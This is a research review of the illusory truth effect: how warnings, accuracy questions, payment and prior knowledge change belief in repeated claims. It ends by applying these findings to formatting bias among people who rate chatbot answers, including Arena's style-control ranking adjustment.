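In the second and third experiments, participants who got the warning before exposure heard it again before the test. The third experiment also compared telling participants that "half" of the claims were false with telling them that "some" were, and found no difference.

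Pooled across the experiments, the effect was 1.42 standard deviations without a warning and 0.68 with a warning before exposure. With a warning only before the test, it was 1.55, which was not significantly different from the effect without a warning. Jalbert and colleagues had expected this, because asking whether a claim is true already implies that it might be false.

Nadarevic and Aßfalg's warning also came just before the test, but it did reduce the effect. The content of the warnings probably explains the difference. People who hear about the effect of repetition have a reason to distrust familiar claims in particular, which they don't get from hearing that half the claims are false.

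This is consistent with Menon and Raghubir's finding that an explanation works only if it comes before people experience the ease. In a truth experiment, the relevant ease arises when people read a statement for the second time, so an explanation given just before the test phase still comes early enough.

### How an early warning works

A warning before exposure lowered ratings of repeated claims but not of new ones, so it does not simply make people more cautious. It reduced belief in repeated true claims about as much as in repeated false ones, and did not consistently improve people's ability to tell true from false. The warning therefore did not seem to help participants spot false claims while reading.

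Another possible explanation is that warned participants later remembered reading a claim in an unreliable list. Jalbert and colleagues think this unlikely because that memory should fade, yet the warning still worked after several days. However, the short and long delays were tested in separate experiments with different kinds of participants. The warning also reduced the effect by only 10 percentage points after several days, compared with about 16 to 18 points after 20 minutes. The effect was smaller after the longer delay, so the proportional reduction was similar, but memory of the source could still explain part of the result.

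Jalbert and colleagues instead suggest that people normally assume that what they read is true, and that a warning leads them to consider alternatives. A warned reader who sees the claim that cycling is the first event in a triathlon might wonder whether swimming comes first. When the claim appears again, remembering that doubt may make it harder to process or give the reader a reason to reject it. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not measure what people were thinking as they read.

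On this account, an early warning changes what people learn from the first reading, so they have less misleading ease to correct for later. It does not lead them to discount ease. Similarly, a teacher would read every essay with possible objections in mind, rather than estimate afterwards how much the handwriting had helped.

Because the warning reduces belief in true claims too, it can make people less accurate when most claims are true. In the third experiment, participants accepted 76% of repeated claims when warned only before the test and 61% when warned before exposure. If 90% of the claims had been true, and participants had accepted true and false claims equally often, they would have been right 71% of the time with the later warning and 59% of the time with the earlier one. Warning people that half of what they read is false therefore helps only if a large share of it is false.

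### Why the pooled evidence shows no clear benefit

Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis combines 366 effect sizes from 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025, with 31,184 participants. It compares ratings of new statements with ratings of statements people had encountered once before. After a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, the average illusory truth effect was 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Warnings that some statements were false did not significantly change the effect, whether they came early or late.

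| When the warning came | Effect with a warning | Effect without a warning | Effect sizes with unclear instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | 0.34 (163 effect sizes) | 0.44 (41) | 162 |
| Before the test | 0.38 (66) | 0.37 (41) | 259 |

The result for warnings before the test agrees with Jalbert and colleagues' results, but the result for warnings before exposure seems to disagree with their finding that such a warning cut the effect by more than half.

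In the *Peer Review File* published with the meta-analysis, a reviewer objected that the pooled comparison counted studies as unwarned if they did not mention a warning. Many older papers do not give their instructions in full, so the unwarned group could have included many studies that did warn people. This would make warnings look less effective than they are. The reviewer also objected to combining warnings given before exposure with those given before the test, because only the earlier ones seemed to work.

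In the published analysis, Ye and colleagues address both objections by analysing the exposure and test phases separately and treating unclear instructions as missing data. They used the studies' other features to estimate the missing values for the analysis comparing the two groups. This avoids assuming that participants received no warning when none was reported, but it cannot establish what they were told. Information about warnings was missing for 44% of the effect sizes for the exposure phase and 71% for the test phase.

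Ye and colleagues suggest that the benefit of early warnings is hard to detect because many experiments already alert people by asking them to judge a statement's truth when they first read it. The effect was much smaller in those experiments, and an explicit warning may add little. This explanation is plausible for those experiments, but they supplied only 78 of the 366 effect sizes. It cannot explain why a warning made no clear difference in the rest.

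The meta-analysis may also have blurred the comparison by grouping together instructions with quite different consequences. Its warned group includes experiments that marked individual statements as true or false during exposure. Marking a statement as true can increase the effect, while marking it as false reduces it. The meta-analysis also excludes conditions that researchers designed to reduce the effect, so it does not test explanations like those of Nadarevic and Aßfalg.

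The pooled estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit. If we treat the two exposure estimates as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.25. That range includes 0.22, the difference that halving an effect of 0.44 would produce. The pooled result does count against a benefit as large in absolute terms as the one of about 0.74 standard deviations that Jalbert and colleagues found.

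Experiments that randomly assign the warning are better evidence of its effect than comparisons between studies that may differ in many other ways. In an online experiment reported in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026) tested a warning that half the statements were false. The warning lowered ratings of repeated statements but not of new ones, and it is reassuring that Jalbert and colleagues, a separate group, found the same pattern in their experiments.

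Navarrete and colleagues also mixed the statements with either obviously true or obviously false ones. People found statements less credible when they appeared among obvious falsehoods, whether or not the statements were repeated. A third experiment, which gave no warning, replicated this result. An untrustworthy context therefore seems to make people more sceptical in general, while a warning specifically weakens the effect of repetition.

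### Saying which statements are false

A warning can also specify which statements are false. In Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis, the average effect was −0.18 when cues during exposure marked statements as false, meaning that people on average judged repeated statements less true than new ones. Without such cues, the average effect was 0.43. People may have simply relied on the cues to identify false statements, rather than correcting for ease.

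People may forget that a statement was labeled false before it stops feeling familiar. Calio describes an experiment in which Brown and Nix told participants which statements were false. A week later, participants rated the repeated false statements as less true than new false ones, but after a month they rated them as more true. A vague label may not work even at first. Pennycook and colleagues marked fake headlines as disputed by fact-checkers, but the label did not significantly reduce the effect of repetition.

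Phrasing may matter too. Ye and colleagues cite research in which repeating headlines phrased as questions did not reliably make them seem truer. A question makes no claim, so it may encourage the doubts that Jalbert and colleagues think a warning produces.

### Telling people to ignore rhyme

The closest precedent for telling readers to ignore a text's style is an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), which Calio describes. Participants judged unfamiliar sayings more accurate when they rhymed ("What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals") than when they had the same meaning without the rhyme ("What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks"). This is presumably because rhyme makes a saying easier to process.

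When McGlone and Tofighbakhsh told people to judge only the content of the statements and not be swayed by their poetic quality, the rhyming versions no longer seemed more accurate. They concluded that these participants had stopped mistaking the ease of processing a rhyme for accuracy.

Rhyme may be easier to discount than repetition because it is visible in the sentence. A reader can replace "reveals" with "unmasks" and ask whether the saying still seems true, but cannot reread a familiar statement as if it were new. Similarly, according to Jalbert and colleagues, stressing accuracy reduces the influence of easy-to-see print more than that of repetition. But in Vogel and colleagues' second experiment, high contrast still raised truth ratings slightly, although participants knew that they were judging truth.

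The rhyme result is also weaker evidence for complete correction than it may seem, because a small advantage for rhymes could have gone undetected. The important test is whether the instruction significantly reduced that advantage.

The instruction may also have changed what participants thought they were rating. When asked how accurately a saying describes human behaviour, they might give it credit for being well put. Telling them to judge only the content makes the question clearer, so the advantage of rhyme could disappear even if no one had misattributed ease or learned to discount it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could make the question equally clear to everyone and tell only half of the participants to ignore the rhyme.

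## Accuracy questions, incentives and knowledge

People answering an accuracy question judge whether a statement is true, without being told anything about the statement or the effect of repetition. In truth experiments, all participants answer this question in the test phase. To study its effect, researchers have some participants answer it in the exposure phase too, while others do an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each statement is.

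The first reading is a good time to ask people whether a statement is true, because repetition has not yet made it easier to process. Someone judging whether the leopard is the fastest land animal has to rely mostly on what they know. They may recall that the cheetah is the fastest, and recall this more readily when they see the statement again. Or they may remember having judged the statement false. A warning just before the test phase comes too late to help in either way.

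If an accuracy question works by making people recall facts, it should help only with claims they can check, and for as long as they know the facts. If it works because people remember their earlier verdicts, it should help even when they were guessing, but only until they forget what they decided. Remembering a guess would also make people more consistent without making them more accurate.

### Claims people can check

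*An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020) reports four experiments in which participants first rated statements for either interest or truth. Everyone then judged the truth of those statements and of new ones. The analysis covered only the false statements.

In the first two experiments, Brashier and colleagues used published norms to pick some claims that people probably could check and others that they probably could not. In the other two, they gave each participant a multiple-choice quiz at the end and counted a claim as known if that person chose the right answer. The table shows how much truer repeated falsehoods seemed than new ones. The figures are in percentage points for the second experiment, which used true-or-false answers, and in points on a six-point scale for the others.

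| Experiment | False claims | After interest ratings | After truth ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (103 online workers) | Probably known | 0.16 | −0.05 |
| Second (99 students) | Probably known | 10 | −3 |
| Second | Probably unknown | 12 | 5 |
| Third (68 students) | Known | 0.29 | −0.12 |
| Third | Unknown | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Fourth (89 students, two-day delay) | Known | 0.20 | −0.09 |
| Fourth | Unknown | 0.14 | 0.17 |

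Truth ratings removed the effect for known claims in every experiment, but never for unknown ones. The benefit's dependence on knowledge was not significant in the second experiment (p = .133), but it was in the third (p = .006) and fourth (p = .033), which measured each person's knowledge directly.

Longer thinking alone seems unlikely to explain the benefit of rating truth in the first experiment. Participants did take longer to rate truth than interest (5.6 seconds per statement against 4.1), but extra thought should also have helped with unknown claims. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, showing statements for longer in the exposure phase was, if anything, associated with a larger repetition effect.

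None of the four negative figures for known claims is significant alone, but combining them gives a p-value of about .02. Participants may have become slightly better at rejecting a falsehood they had already identified once. This would not be over-correction, because the claims were false.

The experiments provide less evidence about accuracy in general. The analysis left out true statements, so it cannot show whether rating truth also changed belief in repeated facts. The same results could also occur if participants had only become warier of everything they knew something about.

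### Headlines and invented brands

Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, used true and false news headlines. In their first experiment, with 172 online workers, repetition raised perceived accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations when participants had first rated the headlines for interest and by 0.10 when they had first rated them for truth. The difference between the two groups was not significant (p = .085). A second experiment with 403 participants found similar effects, 0.38 and 0.13, and the difference was clearly significant.

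But rating headlines for truth did not make people better at telling repeated true headlines from repeated false ones. In the second experiment, participants who had rated interest scored the true headlines 0.62 points higher than the false ones on a four-point scale, and the difference was 0.61 points for those who had rated truth. The accuracy question had removed most of the boost from repetition, but repetition had raised belief in true and false headlines alike.

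Asking people whether headlines were true also did not reduce political bias. Democrats and Republicans rated headlines that suited their side about half a point more accurate than those that did not, whichever rating they had made first.

Participants might have known something about the events in the headlines. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, ruled this out by using claims about invented brands, such as that the nutrients in "Blofensir's product" help reduce tiredness. Labels marked some claims as advertising and others as the results of scientific studies. In the first experiment, 527 people just read the claims and later rated repeated claims as truer than new ones. In the second, 519 people judged each claim's truth as they read it, and repetition had no significant effect.

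No one could have recalled facts about Blofensir, so prior knowledge cannot explain this result. Bell and colleagues suggest that people sometimes remembered their earlier verdicts. They note in support that participants who had judged the claims rated repeated advertising claims as slightly less true than other repeated claims (p = .033), while those who had only read them did not (p = .052). These two results are almost the same, so they are weak evidence that judging and reading had different effects. The two groups were also in separate experiments, and participants were not randomly assigned to judge or read.

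Bell and colleagues considered another explanation, that judging truth makes people notice how unreliable the whole list is. They varied the share of advertising between 20% and 60%, but this did not significantly change the effect of repetition in either experiment. This result does not necessarily contradict the large online experiment in which mostly false statements weakened the effect, because an advertising claim need not be false, and the participants in Bell and colleagues' experiments never learned which claims were false.

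The pooled evidence also suggests that accuracy questions can help with claims people cannot check. Ye and colleagues estimate that repetition had an effect of 0.10 standard deviations when participants judged truth in the exposure phase (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.23). The effect was 0.42 when they did unrelated tasks in that phase (0.34 to 0.50) and 0.47 when they passively read or listened (0.34 to 0.60). Most of these experiments deliberately used statements that people were unlikely to know were true or false.

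After adjustment for other differences between studies, the effect was 0.32 lower when participants judged truth than when they did unrelated tasks. The effect did not differ significantly between unrelated tasks and passive reading, so thinking about truth in particular seems to matter. This is a comparison between studies, but it agrees with the experiments that assigned the task at random.

It is less clear why Brashier and colleagues found so little benefit for unknown claims. Their students rated 100 statements in the exposure phase of the later experiments, compared with 60 in Bell and colleagues' study, so they may have remembered fewer verdicts. The third and fourth experiments also had only 33 to 46 students in each group, so they could easily have missed a halving of the effect for unknown claims.

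### How long the benefit lasts

In *Initial judgment task and delay of the final validity-rating task* (2014), Nadarevic and Erdfelder had participants judge the truth of statements twice. They found no effect of repetition after ten minutes, but according to Bell and colleagues, the effect had returned after a week. Ye and colleagues put the limit at about two days. Brashier and colleagues, however, found that the benefit for known claims remained after two days, and they describe it as persistent.

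These findings are compatible if people forget their verdicts faster than they forget what they know. Nadarevic and Erdfelder used statements that people could not easily check, so their participants had little to rely on except their earlier verdicts. Someone who knows that the cheetah is the fastest land animal will still know it next week, even if they have forgotten rating the statement about the leopard.

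This explanation is untested. Ye and colleagues had too few studies of each kind to examine how the exposure task and the delay interact, and none of these experiments followed known claims for more than two days. Knowing a fact may not protect people from a repeated falsehood if they need a fresh reminder to use what they know. The students in Brashier and colleagues' experiments who first rated how interesting the claims were knew the same sort of facts, but still found repeated falsehoods more believable.

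A teacher who reads and marks an essay in one sitting does not need the benefit to last a week. But an accuracy question at first reading works on a statement that repetition has not yet made easy to read, whereas neat handwriting makes an essay easy to read from the first line, before the teacher can ask whether it is right.

Easy print may keep people from noticing errors at first reading. Brashier and colleagues describe a study by Song and Schwarz that asked what swallowed Joshua in the biblical story. Many people answer such questions even though they know it was Jonah, and they did so more often when the font was easy to read. Since other effects of print have proved fragile, this result needs replication. It fits the idea that ease can stop people from checking a claim. If so, explicitly asking people to check could help even after a claim has felt easy to process.

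### Paying for correct answers

Participants in truth experiments usually have nothing to gain from being right. If they rely on ease because they don't care, paying them for accuracy should reduce the effect. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021), in *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, tested this with 321 people on a German university campus. Participants saw 60 statements for 1.5 seconds each, then judged 120 statements as true or false. One group gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, for a possible bonus of 12 euros. A second group could gain or lose half as much, and a control group had no money at stake.

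The people playing for money took about half a second longer over each answer, so they seem to have tried harder. But the effect of repetition did not differ significantly between the three groups. Overall, participants accepted 63% of the repeated statements and 51% of the new ones.

In an unplanned comparison, the effect was slightly smaller in the two paid groups than in the control group (p = .048), although a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by about 6 to 1. The published averages, 12.1 and 13.4 percentage points, are too close together to give a p-value of .048 with this sample, so one of the figures may be wrong. If the averages are right, the true reduction could still be as large as about 5 points.

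The bigger limitation is that participants knew very few of the answers. They were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, and someone with the average score in the best-paid group would have earned about 50 cents. Half of the repeated statements were true, so people who had to guess did not lower their expected score by leaning towards "true" when a statement felt familiar. Extra effort could have helped only if they had relevant knowledge to draw on. The experiment therefore shows that money does not make people stop relying on ease when they have little else to go on, but it is much weaker evidence about claims they could have checked.

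Nieman Lab describes two further experiments, by Nadia Brashier and David Rand, with more than 1,100 online workers in total. Participants rated 16 trivia statements for interest and then judged those and 16 new ones as true or false. The experimenters told half the participants that they would pick one answer at random and pay a dollar if it was correct. This did not improve accuracy. The second experiment added a reminder of the bonus to every statement, but this had no effect either. The incentives were weak, though, because each answer was worth only a few cents on average.

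Lack of motivation was one possible reason why Menon and Raghubir's late explanations failed, but the incentive studies suggest that greater motivation is not enough, at least without an explanation of what to correct for. People in the test phase are already judging whether statements are true, and paying them for accuracy gives them more reason to judge well without showing them how. An accuracy question at first reading instead gives them a relevant fact, or a judgment of the statement's truth, that they can use later.

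### Does ease override knowledge?

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio, Brashier, Payne and Marsh found that repetition made falsehoods more believable even when participants knew the correct answer, whether the researchers estimated that knowledge from norms or from a quiz at the end. They called this knowledge neglect. The finding challenged psychologists' long-held assumption that repetition matters only when people don't know the answer.

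They also found that the ease-first model, which Calio later used, fitted their data better than its rival, in which people search their knowledge first and rely on ease only if they fail to retrieve the answer.

In Calio's notation ($F$ for relying on ease, $K$ for knowing the answer and $G$ for guessing "true"), and with $F$ again zero for new statements, repetition raises acceptance of a false claim by

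$$F\,[1-(1-K)\,G]\quad\text{(ease first)}$$

$$(1-K)\,F\,(1-G)\quad\text{(knowledge first)}$$

For a true claim, both models predict an increase of $(1-K)\,F\,(1-G)$. The table shows the predicted increase, in percentage points, when $F$ is 0.2 and $G$ is 0.5.

| Probability of retrieving the answer | False claim, ease first | False claim, knowledge first | True claim, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
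| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 | 1 |

The models' predictions differ only for false claims that people know something about, and they differ most when people know the answer well. If people rely on ease before knowledge, repetition should reduce accuracy most when they know the answer well, because they would otherwise have been right. If they rely on knowledge first, repeating a claim they know well to be false should hardly affect their answers.

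Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that the original comparison was unfair to the knowledge-first model. That model had more parameters than the data could determine, because different combinations of ease and guessing made identical predictions. Both models also assumed that people refute falsehoods as well as they recognise truths. But a person can recognise "the fastest land animal is the cheetah" by matching it to memory, while refuting the claim about the leopard requires them to retrieve the right answer and notice the mismatch. After Shechter and Klauer corrected the knowledge-first model, the two models fitted seven existing data sets about equally well.

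They also question how well participants in the earlier experiments knew the facts. According to the norms, only about 60% of people could answer the "known" claims. The quiz showed the correct answer next to the false one, so someone may choose "cheetah" over "leopard" without having thought of cheetahs when reading about leopards. The same objection applies to Brashier and colleagues' quiz, so some of the apparent neglect of knowledge may have been failure to retrieve it.

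To distinguish between the knowledge-first and ease-first models, Shechter and Klauer ran an experiment with 198 online participants that included falsehoods too implausible for almost anyone to believe. Repetition increased acceptance of these by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for true statements. Only the knowledge-first model fitted the results well.

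In a second experiment, 126 students in Freiburg read either a helpful or an irrelevant cue before each statement. For example, the cue "Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not" came before a claim that a helicopter is an aircraft without an engine. Helpful cues made students much more accurate. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, but it did not fit well in absolute terms. Helpful cues also did not reduce the effect of repetition, although the model implies they should. Repetition had a larger effect on true statements than on false ones, contrary to both models.

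Even the result for implausible falsehoods has another explanation. *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements* (Fazio, Rand and Pennycook, 2019) uses a simulation and a preregistered experiment to argue that repetition increases belief in all statements, and that its effect looks smaller for very plausible or very implausible ones because of how the rating task works. For example, multiplying the odds of acceptance by 1.5 raises acceptance of an absurd claim only from 5% to about 7%, a much smaller change than for a claim people are unsure about. Knowledge would then limit how often repetition changes people's answers, even if repetition still influenced them just as strongly.

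In that case, people combine ease and knowledge, without either coming first. This would fit Unkelbach and Greifeneder's finding that explicit advice and ease both influence judgments of truth. The claim that ease overrides knowledge no longer has clear support, but knowledge has not fully protected people either, since repetition raised belief even in the implausible falsehoods.

### Thinking ability and thinking style

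In *Investigating the robustness of the illusory truth effect across individual differences*, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2020) ran seven studies to test whether people who reason well are better at resisting fluency effects. They measured cognitive ability, need for cognitive closure (the wish for definite answers) and reliance on intuition rather than analysis. All seven studies found an effect of repetition, and none of these traits consistently changed its size.

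The preference for analysis overlaps with need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, so these results make it unlikely that need for cognition strongly protects against the truth effect. But the studies could easily have missed a weak relationship, because individual truth effect scores are unreliable, as Calio and colleagues found. The studies show that clever people as a group are susceptible, but they are poor evidence that everyone is equally susceptible.

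Calvillo and Smelter's participants also took a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. Those who scored higher were better at telling true headlines from false ones (r = .26), but they also showed slightly more political bias (r = .12). They gave more credit to true headlines that suited their side and less to false headlines that did not. In Brashier and Rand's experiments, analytic thinkers did not respond to the bonus any more than others.

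### Knowing the answer and being an expert

The experiments on knowledge tested whether a person knew the answer to one question, which is narrower than expertise. An expert knows many such answers and also has a general understanding of the field, which helps in judging unfamiliar claims. For example, a historian who has never read about a particular treaty may still see that its supposed date is implausible.

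Few studies have tested how ease affects experts judging material in their own field. The research described here mostly used students and online workers judging trivia, headlines or product claims. Brashier and colleagues mention one study of experienced evaluators, by O'Connor and Cheema, which found that professors give higher grades when they teach a course again and that judges on *Dancing with the Stars* give higher scores in later seasons. Brashier and colleagues attribute this to repetition. If so, practice at evaluating does not protect people from the effects of ease and may even create that ease. But professors may also teach better the second time, and contestants may improve.

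Older adults are a more indirect comparison, since they have had longer to acquire general knowledge. In a 2017 study by Brashier and colleagues, repeating falsehoods such as the one about the leopard did not sway older adults. Brashier and colleagues believe that older adults use their knowledge spontaneously, while younger ones need a prompt. But age differs from expertise in many ways, and a single study cannot show which difference matters.

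Experts will probably resist fluency effects best when judging specific claims they can check, especially if someone asks them to check. A history teacher who knows when a war began may still miss a wrong date in a smoothly written essay, just as Brashier and colleagues' students missed errors about facts they knew. Asking the teacher to verify the dates should help, but it would help much less if the teacher had never studied the period.

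The effect of accuracy questions is less clear when experts judge overall quality. A teacher cannot decide whether an argument deserves a 7 or an 8 by recalling a fact, so an accuracy question may keep handwriting from influencing the part of the mark that depends on facts, but not the rest.

Experts may also lose more than novices by distrusting ease of reading. Nahon and colleagues' results suggest that ease of reading tracks what people already know. If this holds for whole fields, a sentence that reads easily to a historian is more likely to be true than one that reads easily to a novice, and a sentence the historian stumbles over is more likely to contain a mistake. A general instruction to ignore how easily a text reads would deprive the historian of that signal, but a request to check the claims would not.

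## Reducing formatting bias in human raters

Companies that build language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, often ask people to pick the better of two answers to the same question, then use these choices to rank models and train new ones. The answers usually differ in layout as well as content, because models can add headings, lists and bold type with markdown, typed symbols that chat programs display as formatting. Formatting bias is a preference for an answer because of its layout when its content is no better.

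Many of the published comparisons come from sites that collect votes from ordinary users. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 under the research group LMSYS and now belongs to a company called Arena. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models side by side and vote. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard, which occasionally shows users two competing answers during their ordinary chats and lets them choose the left one, the right one, "both good" or "both bad". The votes on both sites don't show why a person preferred an answer.

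### What a vote for the neater answer could mean

Suppose someone asks how to replace the inner tube of a bicycle tyre. Numbered steps make the answer more useful, because the reader can look away to do one step and then find their place again. Someone else asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. Putting "generally safe" in bold makes that answer quicker to take in, but no more likely to be right. If this person trusts the answer more because it was easy to read, they have mistaken ease of reading for quality. Both people vote for the formatted answer, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two votes.

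People may also take features of an answer as signs of effort. Scale AI found that users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and suspects that they associated the wait with more careful thought. If so, this is a fairly clear case of misreading a cue, because waiting doesn't make an answer more useful. But Scale AI acknowledges that the slower answers may also have been better in ways its analysis missed.

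An experiment could test whether raters prefer a format because it makes answers more useful or because they mistake ease of reading for accuracy. Researchers would lay out the same words in two ways, plant a factual error in half of the answers and randomly assign each rater to one version. Raters would judge how likely the answer was to be correct and then use it, for instance to find a detail or complete a task. If formatting made them faster or more successful, they would be right to value it. If it only made them more confident, in flawed and sound answers alike, they would be mistaking ease for accuracy. Formatting could both help raters and inflate their confidence, so asking only which version they prefer would not show why they prefer it.

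Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* used one part of this design, having crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. It reports a worrying bias in how these evaluators rated answers with factual errors. The arena analyses of formatting are observational. LMSYS said in *Does style matter?* (2024) that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and markdown, but Arena still relied on ordinary votes when it extended the analysis to emojis and tone in April 2025. Those votes show that people choose longer and more formatted answers more often, but not how much of that preference is a mistake.

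### Showing both answers in the same format

The most direct way to reduce formatting bias is to show raters both answers as plain text, so that formatting doesn't make one easier to read. Giving both answers similar headings and lists should also work, since people mainly notice differences in reading ease.

This proposal comes from psychology research rather than from trials with raters of AI answers. But it depends less than the others on disputed theory, because raters can't prefer one answer for its appearance when both look alike.

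Making two answers look alike without changing anything else is difficult. A program can easily delete markdown symbols, but that turns an answer written as twelve bullet points into disconnectedfragments while leaving an answer written in paragraphs intact, so raters would now be biased against the formatted answer. Another language model could rewrite both answers as prose, but it might also tidy up a muddled explanation or drop an important qualification, and raters would then partly be judging the rewriter's changes.

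Developers could instead ask every model for the same layout. Scale AI noticed that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, did not consistently format their answers in markdown and tended to rank lower. It saw prompting for markdown as an alternative, but showed raters the raw output and corrected for formatting statistically. Prompting would have made the answers more alike without a rewriter. But the leaderboard would then have ranked answers written under Scale AI's formatting instructions, which may differ from the answers users normally get.

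Putting every answer in the same format also prevents raters from judging how well a model uses formatting. A model that uses tables when they help should get some credit for it. Raters could first compare the content in plain text, then see the original answers and rate their presentation separately. Whoever uses the ratings could then decide how much presentation should count. This takes more of the raters' time and doesn't correct for length, which predicts votes much better than formatting does.

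### Telling raters to disregard layout

Asking raters to judge only the content takes less work than changing the layout. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for testing AI judges, annotators compared two answers on five criteria, "focusing only on their content", and wrote two or three sentences to explain each judgment. *PaperOrchestra* (2026) had people compare research papers and told them to ignore conference templates and author names, and not to base their decision solely on length. These instructions are sensible, but every rater followed the same ones, and measuring their effect would require a comparison group without them.

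Developers could give raters an instruction like the one that seemed to stop people from finding rhyming sayings more accurate, which is the closest experimental precedent. They could also explain to raters that headings and lists can make an answer seem more accurate than it is. Similar explanations reduced the illusory truth effect but didn't eliminate it. If Menon and Raghubir's results apply here, raters should get the explanation before they read the answers, and those who have already compared dozens of pairs that day may no longer have the attention to use it.

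Instructed raters may over-correct. Researchers could check for this by including pairs with identical wording and different layouts. If the raters usually picked the plain version even when the other version's layout did no harm, they would have over-corrected.

A rater who follows the instruction perfectly can still get the bicycle question wrong, because the numbered steps do help. A more accurate instruction would be to give credit for layout only when it makes something easier to find or follow. But raters may have no reliable way to tell helpful layout from layout that merely feels easy.

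### Checking correctness before choosing

Raters can also look for errors before they say which answer they prefer. In *PRIMEAPE*, annotators read both answers for contradictions and factual inconsistencies and consulted reliable sources before comparing the answers. They rejected an example if it required specialised knowledge, if checking the facts would take more than 15 minutes, or if they did not feel confident judging it.

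These rules should make the remaining judgments more trustworthy. They also exclude the questions where raters have the least information beyond how easy an answer is to read, so we may learn little from the results about how people judge answers they can't check.

The psychological support comes from experiments in which judging a claim's truth at first reading reduced the effect of repetition, most clearly for claims people could check. Formatting differs from repetition because a list, like neat handwriting, makes an answer easier to read from the start. Raters who find no errors in either answer may also choose whichever was easier to read. That would be harmless if both answers were correct, but not if the raters had missed an error.

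In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with an automated audit of factual accuracy. For a random sample of comparisons, a program picks out claims that can be verified on the web, and AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. If only one answer makes checkable claims, it ties if those claims are true overall and loses if they are false. The audit counts for 25% of the combined ranking by default.

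Arena checked more than two million claims this way. About 87% of those in its main text arena were true. Models that people preferred tended to be slightly more accurate, but the correlation was weak. This fits the worry that voters overlook errors, but it does not show that formatting hid them. Voters also care whether an answer addresses their question, and an answer with no factual claims can be accurate but useless. When most claims are true, many pairs of answers may also differ only in minor details. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), the audit checks claims more pedantically than an average person would. When the combined ranking launched, users had to turn it on themselves.

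### Choosing raters who can check

Asking raters to check correctness helps little if they can't tell which answer is correct. Developers can recruit people who know the subject, but this costs more. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human comparisons, did not screen its general annotators for specific expertise. The paper suggests that these annotators may have preferred answers suited to beginners over answers that assumed prior knowledge, and that its English data favour longer responses.

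This preference may not be a bias, since a beginner who chooses the simpler of two correct answers has chosen the one that will help them most. A specialist might find the same answer tedious and choose a terse one that beginners can't follow. Specialists are better able to spot errors, but their taste in presentation may not reflect what other readers need.

General education does not seem to remove the preference for formatting. Of the users in Scale AI's sample, 57% had postgraduate training or a degree and a professional job, yet users still tended to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. However, most of their questions needed no more than a high school or undergraduate education to answer, and only 12% were about coding. Both answers may often have been right, in which case picking the more readable one was reasonable. Educated users may also lack expertise in the subject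 they ask about, as when a doctor asks about tax law.

Difficult questions can't replace expert raters either. In November 2025, Arena launched a leaderboard based on the 5.5% of its prompts that it classed as expert-level (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). The people who ask such questions may know the field well or may be asking because they don't. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, still treats length and formatting as possible sources of bias.

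Researchers could test the value of expertise by giving specialists and non-specialists the same pairs of answers, in which the correct answer is plain and the wrong one is well formatted. Specialists should choose the wrong answer less often, at least when the error concerns a specific fact they know.

### Correcting the ranking with style control

Arena's main remedy leaves the voting alone and adjusts the ranking afterwards. It starts with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model $m$ a strength $\beta_m$ and predicts the outcome of a comparison from the difference in strength. Ignoring ties, the probability that model A beats model B is

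$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B)}}$$

Style control adds terms for differences between the two answers:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k)}}$$

$$z_k=\text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_{A,k}-f_{B,k}}{f_{A,k}+f_{B,k}}\right)$$

Here $f_{A,k}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in model A's answer, such as its number of headings, and $\gamma_k$ is how strongly that feature predicts votes. The normalisation puts the features on a common scale. A regression estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients $\gamma_k$ together from all the votes, and Arena then ranks the models by strength alone.

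Dividing by the sum makes the differences proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The formula works less well for rare features such as headings, because one heading against none produces the same difference as ten against none.

The table shows the coefficients that LMSYS published in August 2024.

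| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Suppose two models are equally strong and their answers are equally long, but model A's answer is one unit higher on each of lists, headings and bold. If LMSYS normalised the features in the usual way, one unit is one standard deviation. The style terms add 0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019 = 0.074, so model A's predicted win rate rises from 50% to 51.8%. If its answer is also one unit longer, the total rises to 0.323 and the win rate to 58.0%.

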